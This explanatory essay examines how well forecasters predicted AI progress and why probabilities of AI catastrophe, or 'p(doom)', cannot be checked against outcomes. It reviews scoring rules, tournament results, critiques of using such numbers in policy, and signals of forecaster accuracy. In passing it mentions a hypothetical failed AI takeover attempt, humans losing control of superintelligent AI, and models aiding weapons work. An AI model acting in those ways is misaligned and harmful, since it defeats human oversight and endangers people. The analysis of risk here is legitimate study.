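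The wording affects which proofs count. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round of the panel, asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The Riemann proof easily meets that description, but Alpöge's guidance disqualifies it under the AI Impacts wording. A forecaster who read quickly and missed "assist" would have answered a much harder question.

### Whether months of work prevented the error

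The slow tournament and the fast survey both underestimated AI, so months of work did not prevent the tournament's participants from making this mistake. The work may have made their error smaller, but this is hard to tell because the two groups forecast different achievements and the survey's respondents had an extra year of news, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nobody published a comparison of the tournament participants' Olympiad forecasts from before and after the work.

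Tournament participants beat the public by a wide margin across the 38 questions. This is good evidence that skill, knowledge and effort together improve forecasts, but it doesn't show how much effort alone contributes. The superforecasters had the strongest forecasting records of anyone in the tournament, but they gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

AI Digest's respondents filled in a survey form and came much closer. Their questions were easier in one respect because they looked only a year ahead instead of nearly three. The form also showed each benchmark's current score, and by then it was well known how fast such scores could rise. Some of those who explained their low Cybench forecasts cited the test's difficulty and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Looking up a trend takes a few minutes, and for questions like these it probably helped more than another month of argument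 would have.

Effort helped so little because nearly all the forecasters made the same error, which was to expect AI to improve too slowly. Debate and averaging reduce noise, and the tournament's median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. More time would have helped only if it had led people to question their shared assumption.

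### Faster progress and the size of the risk

Among individual participants, accuracy and risk estimates were unrelated, so the results don't show that people who underestimated AI also underestimated its dangers. As a group, the experts gave the four AI results more than twice the superforecasters' average probability, and they also gave higher estimates of extinction. But they overestimated climate technology by more than the superforecasters did, so they may expect more change of every kind.

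The chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 depends on whether very capable AI arrives by then and on how likely it is to cause one if it does. Progress in AI bears most directly on the first factor. In the 2023 project on the disagreement about AI risk, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. If they raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. For a nearer date such as 2030, the same evidence of progress would affect their estimate far more, because they thought such AI unlikely to arrive so soon.

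Fast progress can also affect the second part, if it leaves less time for safety research and regulation. Someone might see a 10% chance that AI develops fast, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it develops slowly, with a 0.1% risk, which gives an overall risk of 0.59%. Then an AI wins Olympiad gold, which they had thought 60% likely if progress was fast and 5% likely if it was slow. Their probability of fast development rises from 10% to 57%, and their estimate of the overall risk rises to 2.9%. Someone who thought fast and slow development equally dangerous would have no reason to change their risk estimate after the same result.

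People disagree in the same way about the Riemann proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky said the problem had been named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced ...", and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams takes the possible danger seriously but suggests that the models' ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that they might struggle to plan a wedding. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view should now give a higher estimate of the risk, but someone who never treated mathematics as a sign of danger has little reason to change theirs.

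OpenAI's rating for weapons assistance is more relevant to catastrophe risk than any mathematics result. AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating would rise, and Epoch AI thinks this was mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people with biology. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees. But they were wrong not to expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was enough for the higher rating. They therefore underestimated a hazard as well as progress. The rating describes only what a model could help someone do, while the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone tries and whether safeguards stop them.

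## What calibration can be shown for an event that has never happened

Forecasters now have a patchy track record on AI progress but none on AI catastrophe. Simple arithmetic shows that they could never build up much of a record on catastrophe.

Suppose one person thinks that events of a certain kind happen 1% of the time and another thinks 5%. Out of 75 possible events, the first expects 0.75 to happen and the second expects 3.75. An analyst could side with the second person if at least three happen. This rule would wrongly favor the second person about 4% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and correctly favor them about 73% of the time if it were 5%. Researchers usually want the first figure to be at most 5% and the second to be at least 80%. The standard approximate formula gives 75 as the number of events needed to meet both targets, but an exact calculation gives 110. The events also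 have to be independent, so 110 forecasts about the same AI system would not be enough, and human extinction cannot provide repeated events because it can happen only once.

It takes fewer events to tell which of two forecasts is more accurate when the forecasts are further apart. By the end of the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. In eight independent trials, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1% if the sceptics were right and 83% if the concerned group were right. Eight trials would therefore be enough to separate the two estimates, but nobody can run even two.

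### Scores when nothing happens

The table compares the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is the log loss that Schneider and Schramm used for language models. Lower scores are better on both. The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events.

| Forecast of extinction | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it does | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it does |
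|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.051 | 3.0 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 2.000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If nothing happens, the lower forecast scores better by 0.005 points on the Brier score, a hundredth of what a 50% forecast would score. On the logarithmic score it does better by 0.051, about 7% of what a 50% forecast would score. The scoring rules differ much more if the event happens. Although the lower forecast was 50,000 times smaller than the higher one, its Brier penalty is only 0.2 points larger, while its logarithmic penalty is almost 11 points larger.

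After extinction, nobody would be left to penalize forecasts that were too low. Anyone who checks an extinction forecast will find that extinction hasn't happened, so the lowest forecast will always score best. A forecaster who cared only about the score should therefore say zero, whatever they believe. But mass death and some kinds of disempowerment could leave people able to score the forecasts.

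### Quiet years

Every year without a catastrophe is some evidence for the lower estimates. How much depends on the deadline. Take two claims made at the end of 2026, that the risk by 2100 is 50% and that it is 5%, and suppose that the risk is the same in each of the 74 years. The chance of getting through three years safely is then:

- If the risk by 2100 is 50%: 0.5^(3/74) = 97.2%
- If the risk by 2100 is 5%: 0.95^(3/74) = 99.8%

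Dividing the first by the second gives 0.974, so three years without a catastrophe cut the odds on the higher claim by less than 3%. Someone who started out thinking the two claims equally likely would now give the higher one a 49.3% chance. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would cut the odds by slightly less than half.

Claims with short deadlines are much easier to test. Suppose one person says there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years and another says the chance is close to zero. Three years without a catastrophe would halve the odds that the first person is right, so someone who thought the two claims equally likely would go from 50% to 33% confidence in the first. Paul Christiano's remark in November 2026 that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1% falls in between in how easily it can be tested. A year without a catastrophe would cut the odds that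 10% was the right figure, rather than 1%, by 9%.

Assuming constant risk makes years without a catastrophe look more informative than they probably are. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect most of the danger to come with AI far more capable than today's. If they are right, the years before it arrives provide almost no evidence for or against their estimates. A failed takeover attempt by an AI system would be much stronger evidence than another year without extinction.

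### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

If forecasts of catastrophe can't be tested directly, the next best evidence is whether skill carries over from long-range questions that can be tested. Few old long-range forecasts are usable for this. Open Philanthropy notes that they are often too imprecise to judge or depend on figures that are no longer reliable.

The best evidence comes from questions that Philip Tetlock put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the last deadlines had passed in 2022. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 suspects, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. These are the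 average forecasts for 25 years ahead:

| Topic | Forecasters | Events that happened | Events that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 52% | 13% |
| Borders | Specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders | Others | 41% | 14% |

On average, all four sets of forecasts were more accurate than assigning every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists did better than other educated forecasters on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Their advantage came mostly from distinguishing cases where the event would happen from cases where it wouldn't, since both groups were fairly well calibrated.

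A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures discrimination by how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while scores on borders fell from about 86% to 75%.

Most people made their 63 nuclear forecasts in about an hour, or roughly one a minute. So specialists in at least some subjects can make useful long-range forecasts very quickly.

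It is doubtful that expertise improves forecasts of AI catastrophe. The follow-up discusses a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps when events have regular causes, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check each one, whereas borders change in many different ways. AI catastrophe looks more like border changes, because people disagree about how it would happen and which conditions are necessary. Joe Carlsmith tried to list the conditions in six steps, but forecasters who used his list still disagreed.

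The result on nuclear weapons also rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of building a bomb, and the specialists' advantage would have shrunk if Iran had done so and its neighbours had followed. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics on which forecasters had a fair chance of doing well. They also offered only multiples of 10% as answers and told people to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so 65% of answers were zero. The study is therefore almost useless for testing calibration below 10%.

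The study's closest question to extinction was about nuclear war, defined as the use of at least one nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons gave this an average chance of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No such war occurred, so the specialists scored better. A single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed that ranking on both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

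Tetlock and colleagues say nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those 25 years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a catastrophe is 28%, so the world could easily have been lucky. They recommend logarithmic scoring because it heavily penalizes forecasters who give a near-zero probability to a disaster that then happens.

### Calibration near zero

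Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that its users were especially well calibrated at low probabilities, and more often erred by giving too high a chance to events they considered likely. But a low probability can be 5% or one in a million, and track records are informative only about the first. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to a thousand independent events and none of them happens, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

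Prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as a probability, have a well-known bias in which unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply. Confirming this bias takes more data than people expect. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined 178 settled questions on the prediction market Polymarket. Of the 33 priced between 20% and 30%, only 12% came true, about half of what the prices implied. The paper concludes that 178 questions are too few to establish the bias, because this gap was the largest of ten its author could have picked and could be due to chance. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* analyzed only 64 yes-or-no questions about AI.

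Good calibration in one setting may not carry over to another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) argues that pooling markets on different topics can hide large differences in their calibration, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that calibration in sports markets depends strongly on how long is left before the result. An AI forecast for 2100 differs from the questions in these markets in both topic and time horizon.

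Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute want to test whether top forecasters can distinguish very small probabilities, partly by using simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Morris says this matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, a reader, replied that people probably overestimate such small risks more often than they underestimate them, because they rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and would call them 0.001%.

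Trying to be humble can raise people's estimates of small probabilities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Being 99% sure there won't be one feels arrogant to him, so he says 5%. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. They can study past eruptions, whereas there are no past AI catastrophes to study. Someone who says 5% for AI might have better reasons than this man, but ignorance alone doesn't justify that estimate.

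Morris reports that the tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction but gave similar answers to many of the short-range questions about AI. The outcomes of those questions therefore can't help to show whose long-range estimates deserve trust.

### The argument against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on estimates of this kind. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a good record, and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI. They add that a democratic state must be able to justify limits on people's freedom, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, and that it cannot do so with a guess.

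Their first premise is that there is no suitable reference class, or set of similar past cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many serious risks have no clear reference class and that forecasts of them can still be useful. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

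Forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine are a good example of people combining scattered evidence into a number. But forecasters could watch troops gather at the border, Russia had seized Crimea only eight years earlier, and they learned the outcome within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and human extinction from AI has much less precedent than the invasion did.

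Even many past cases might not make an extinction estimate reliable. titotal takes a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the estimate seriously, because the pattern has to hold for attacks ten million times larger than any in the data, and a slight deviation from it could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

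The second premise is that there is no adequate theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts that nobody has ever seen because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Researchers can then use physics and nuclear test data to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalents are calculations that assume a machine needs about as much computing power as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones behind the asteroid estimates, and the calculations do not cover whether people would lose control.

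The Metaculus employee argues that everyone uses some model of where AI is heading, and that events can show whose model is better. If people who compare AI to nuclear weapons keep predicting its progress and effects better than people who compare it to search engines, that is a reason to listen to them. We can score predictions about the next two years this way, but not arguments from theory. The tournament's results suggest we shouldn't expect too much from this, though, since people who predict progress well don't necessarily judge danger well.

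Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is that nobody can test subjective forecasts of rare events. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster knows every probability, and a second knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that each person would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Scoring forecasts would therefore never reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

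Those totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the small difference in skill. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions, and most of the luck cancels out. Under otherwise identical assumptions, about 100,000 shared questions would be enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of them would have true probabilities below 1%. That is still far more than any tournament has asked. For someone who never goes below one in a thousand, about ten million shared questions would be needed. So the premise holds in practice for tiny risks, but "undetectable" is too strong for people who say 1% when they should say 0.5%.

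They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they say a person with a wide range in mind should report the upper end. They concede in a footnote that the best answer is actually the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%. This is far above 0.01%, but it isn't a bias, because it is also the right figure to use for a bet.

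If anyone's numbers deserve weight, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because specialists have tended to forecast worse than trained generalists. The nuclear forecasts show that specialists don't always forecast worse.

### From unreliable numbers to policy

These arguments make a strong case that nobody can demonstrate the accuracy of a p(doom), but they don't settle what a government should do. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace points out that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, whether or not it writes down a number. She thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

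A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection, that their claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader also asked why they would require policies to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. For the same reason, they don't examine how forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a respectable political principle rather than a finding about forecasts. Someone who thinks companies should show that a dangerous product is safe before selling it could accept all three premises and reach the opposite conclusion.

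The premises most weaken cost-benefit calculations that multiply a probability by billions of deaths. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01% cuts the expected harm by a factor of a hundred, and no available evidence can rule out either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

### Alternatives to a single probability

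A single percentage can't show how much of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You don't know which side will come up, and you don't know what is on the other three. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes describing such cases with two numbers from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory:

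- Belief is the weight of the evidence for an outcome. One side certainly has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

The gap of 3/6 reflects ignorance about the three unseen sides, so giving a single probability requires an assumption about them. Lohn gets 1/3 by assuming that the unseen sides are like the seen ones, while someone who gave each unseen side an even chance of a star would get 5/12.

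For AI, each expert would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn's probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. Two experts could therefore both write "25%" on a survey, one with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, and the other with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The second expert should be ready to change their mind drastically after learning almost anything.

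Two people could have the same Belief in catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, as the two sides did at the start of the 2023 project. One might have 0.05% for catastrophe, 49.95% against it and 50% ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The other might have 0.05% for, 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance, which gives 25%. They would disagree only about the evidence for safety. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

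Combining experts' answers is harder. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst treats conflicts between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
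|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, the chance that neither expert's evidence is any good is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which leaves a Belief of 32%. If the experts have read the same articles, they aren't independent, so Lohn recommends a kind of averaging instead, which gives a Belief of 5.2% for the less reliable experts.

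So the same two opinions can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that people may be less accurate with Belief than with probability because they have had less practice. The method is also no easier to test, since an expert with a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 90% will not look wrong whether or not the catastrophe happens. Lohn replies that the aim is to communicate risk better, not just to measure it. He recommends still asking for the probability and adding two questions, about how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

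Another option, which Morris suggests, is to ask for conditional forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is if society adopts one policy or another, instead of how likely it is overall. This would address another reader's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. The chance of an asteroid disaster without any human response is well defined, but AI exists only because people build it, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable. An overall probability of AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it, and a policymaker can't tell from the number what difference a new law would make.

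Conditional forecasts can also expose mistakes before any catastrophe happens. The Metaculus employee imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives the attack a 1% chance. 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so their current estimate should be at least ten times higher.

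## How to tell careful forecasts from careless ones

Because readers can't check a p(doom) against outcomes, they can look instead at how well the forecaster does on other questions and how the forecaster arrived at the number. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected 89 correlations between such signals and accuracy from 16 papers. They then compared the main signals directly, using data from 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. When a signal came from a person's forecasts, they measured the signal on half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half. Positive numbers in the table mean better accuracy.

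| Signal | Correlation with accuracy | Needs known outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | Yes |
| First forecasts close to the group's | 0.52 | No |
| Small revisions | 0.45 | No |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 | No |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | No |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | No |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 | No |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | No |

Each correlation implies a chance that, of two forecasters picked at random, the one with the better signal is also more accurate. If the measures follow bell curves, that chance is about three in four for a correlation of 0.74, two in three for 0.52, and 59% for 0.27.

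The signals people usually rely on are at the bottom of the table. Forecasters who called themselves experts or had advanced degrees were no more accurate than others. Fame may even be a bad sign, because in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, those whom governments and the media consulted more often were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Most p(doom) figures that newspapers quote come from famous people. But nearly all of this evidence is about politics and economics, and Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that there is little research on other subjects.

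### Past accuracy

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) measured how soon a track record becomes useful, using 326 volunteers in a 2018 tournament with 188 geopolitical questions. The volunteers first spent an average of 51 minutes on reasoning tests, questionnaires about how they think, and a political quiz. Together with age, gender and education, these explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people. Once 20 questions had known answers, people's records predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did. After 80 questions, the best model explained 57% of the differences.

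Track records also become less informative over time. Accuracy on the first half of the 2018 questions correlated at only 0.36 with accuracy on the second half. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the usual correlation from one year to the next at about 0.45, well below the 0.74 for two random halves of the same questions. A forecaster who did very well in 2015 is still likely to be more accurate than an unknown one, but by less than their old ranking suggests.

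Giving better forecasters more weight makes a crowd more accurate. On 64 new questions, the plain average of 202 people's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271, where lower is better, and the weighted averages scored between 0.236 and 0.251. Weighting by the tests and questionnaires alone gave a score of 0.239, almost as good as the best. An organiser could therefore identify better forecasters before any of them had a record, although Himmelstein and colleagues needed earlier outcomes to learn how much weight to give each test.

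It is less clear that this would change an estimate of AI catastrophe, because weighting matters only if the people with higher weights give different answers:

Weighted average = plain average + r × (spread of weights ÷ average weight) × spread of estimates

Here r is the correlation between the weight each forecaster gets and their estimate, and the spreads are standard deviations. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on questions with known answers was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so r would be close to zero. Suppose r were 0.15, the weights had a spread of half their average, and the estimates had a spread of 10 percentage points. Weighting would then move the average estimate by 0.75 percentage points. Choosing forecasters by their records is sensible, but it probably won't settle the disagreement about long-term risk.

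### Coherence

Readers can check whether someone's probabilities are consistent without knowing any outcomes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, many respondents had to give the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. Anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20, so the probability shouldn't be lower for the longer period. It was lower in 555 answers (3%) from 206 people (7%), though another passage in the appendix gives 196 people. Grace and colleagues dropped those answers.

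Many of these people probably misread the question. Someone who wrote 50%, 30% and 20% may have been dividing the total among three periods, expressing a reasonable belief in the wrong format. Grace and colleagues also dropped 117 answers that each added up to 100% from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Having misread a similar question, these people may have made the same mistake in an answer such as 20%, 30% and 50%, even though its probabilities rise.

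The researchers removed these people's faulty answers but kept their other ones. The extinction question asked for a single number, so the only answers they could reject were two outside 0 to 100%. The survey's 5% median therefore includes estimates from people who had misread other questions. Removing those people's estimates would probably change the median little. But 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would just reach 10% if everyone removed had given less than that. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could check.

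Coherence is one of the better signals of forecasting accuracy. In research that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, scores on an 18-question coherence test correlated at 0.50 with accuracy, and scores on a nine-question version correlated at 0.39. Both correlations were higher than those for the reasoning tests in the table, though the studies involved different people and questions.

But a person can be coherent and still badly wrong. Someone who answers 0% to every question about AI catastrophe never contradicts themselves. Falling probabilities are a good reason to distrust an estimate, but rising ones are only weak evidence in its favor because they are easy to produce.

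A related signal is whether people know when to skip a question. Bennett and Steyvers gave forecasters some questions with no correct answer, and those who skipped more of them tended to be more accurate on the other questions (correlation 0.46). Surveys that require a number from everyone don't collect this information.

### Fine-grained numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he thought the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to introduce a test of whether exact numbers are worth having.

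"The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment" took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to match the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. One version had seven categories, like a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain". Another had three, for low, moderate and high confidence. The coarsest had two, because a phrase like "we judge" means only that something is more likely than not. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with seven categories, although it could have helped by pulling overconfident forecasts away from 0 and 100%. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short deadlines.

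This shows that the differences between tournament forecasters' numbers contain information, but someone can say "11.3%" without having been careful. A better sign of care is giving different numbers to different questions. Someone who gives 5% for extinction by 2030, extinction by 2100 and the death of a tenth of humanity probably hasn't thought about the three questions separately.

The evidence is also weakest for small probabilities. According to Kokotajlo, the tournament's organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, but rounding can distort estimates most below that range. If estimates are rounded to the midpoints of seven equal categories, 1% becomes about 7%. If 1% is right, this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.007 points, but it raises the expected deaths from extinction from 80 million to 560 million.

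### Written reasons

A forecast is easier to assess when it comes with reasons. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested which kinds of reasons accurate forecasters write. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster guessed at Kim's mood, writing that when he feels ignored, he goes to great lengths to get attention. Another gave a starting point for a base rate, writing that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

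The researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes from words such as "year", "last" and "average". They used other software to measure two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing opposing considerations ("however"), and elaborative complexity means piling up support for one side ("moreover"). They scored only the first explanation a person wrote for each question, so later news couldn't improve it. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlations with accuracy for the paper's two studies:

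| What the forecaster's reasons contain | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| More words | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Focus on the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Karvetski and colleagues found that both kinds of complexity went with accuracy, though they had expected only the dialectical kind to. The dialectical kind had the stronger link. Both may be linked to accuracy partly because keen forecasters write more of everything. The researchers also found that training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made people's reasons look more like those of superforecasters. This is some evidence that these habits of reasoning help, but the training taught several skills at once.

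Readers can check these signals before outcomes are known, but the signals are less useful for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Both sides in the 2023 project on AI risk used comparison classes, so a program that counted them would have given both sides credit. A focus on the future is also hard to avoid when the subject is machines that don't exist yet. Readers can still check whether the forecaster considered more than one comparison class and gave a serious reason for the opposite view. But once writers know that readers look for these signs, they can add them without thinking any harder.

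### Revisions and response time

Tournament forecasters who deliberated longer and revised more often tended to be more accurate. Readers can easily see revisions to a p(doom) if its author keeps a dated record. Joe Carlsmith, for example, published an increase in his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. A revision is a better sign of care if the author explains it, since an unexplained change may only be noise. A number that someone gave once on a podcast doesn't show how long they deliberated or whether they have revised it.

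Response time is most useful for catching people who didn't read the question. The AI Impacts question about extinction from "future AI advances" has 22 words, which take an adult five or six seconds to read, so an answer after two seconds is almost certainly careless. Above that minimum, time is a poor guide, because specialists may answer quickly and a slow respondent may just have left the page open. Nobody seems to have tested whether dropping the fastest answers changes a survey's estimate of AI risk.

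### Cooke's method

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a formal way to weight experts when nobody can score the main question. Analysts first test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst writes ten or more test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
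2. For each question, experts give a low, middle and high value. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
3. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each of the four resulting ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck. An information score rewards narrow ranges.
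5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is too low. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real question.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls into the four ranges 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. That expert's calibration score is 0.68. For a second expert the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3, so the truth lies outside the 90% range seven times out of ten. The second expert's score is 0.0001, which is too low for narrow ranges to make up the difference.

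Himmelstein and colleagues tried a simpler version with their political quiz. They measured overconfidence on 50 true-or-false statements by subtracting each person's share of correct answers from their average confidence. More overconfident people tended to make slightly worse forecasts, with a correlation of about 0.15. But the quiz was a weak test of Cooke's method, because people who got one statement right were not much more likely to get others right. In a second tournament in 2019, which used a 15-statement version, they were no more likely to.

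For AI catastrophe, the main difficulty is choosing test questions. Questions about benchmark scores or company revenue would show who follows AI closely and knows the limits of their knowledge. But the 2022 tournament results give little reason to think these people would be better at judging the chance of extinction. Ten questions are also too few to show whether someone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. The method is most useful for removing experts who are wildly overconfident about everything.

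### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can score forecasters without waiting for an outcome by rewarding them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced this method, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. In a typical version, the organisers recruit two skilled groups and keep them apart. Each person gives one number, their forecast of the other group's median. When both groups have finished, the organisers pay people according to how close they came.

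One method rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer to a question. In theory, if they expect that group to be honest and well informed, their best strategy is to estimate the truth. This gives them a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, because they can collect the reward this year. Karger and colleagues tested the method mainly as an incentive, but suggested that the scores could also identify skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein could not check this in their own data because the Good Judgment Project had never asked people to predict one another's forecasts.

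The closest evidence is in the second row of Atanasov and Himmelstein's table, which shows that people whose first forecasts were close to the group's were usually more accurate on other questions. This is because a group's combined forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts. In another experiment they describe, closeness to the group was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones, so it is more useful for spotting careless answers than for finding the best forecaster. They predict that measures of this kind would be the most valuable in a tournament on existential risk, but nobody has tested that prediction against outcomes.

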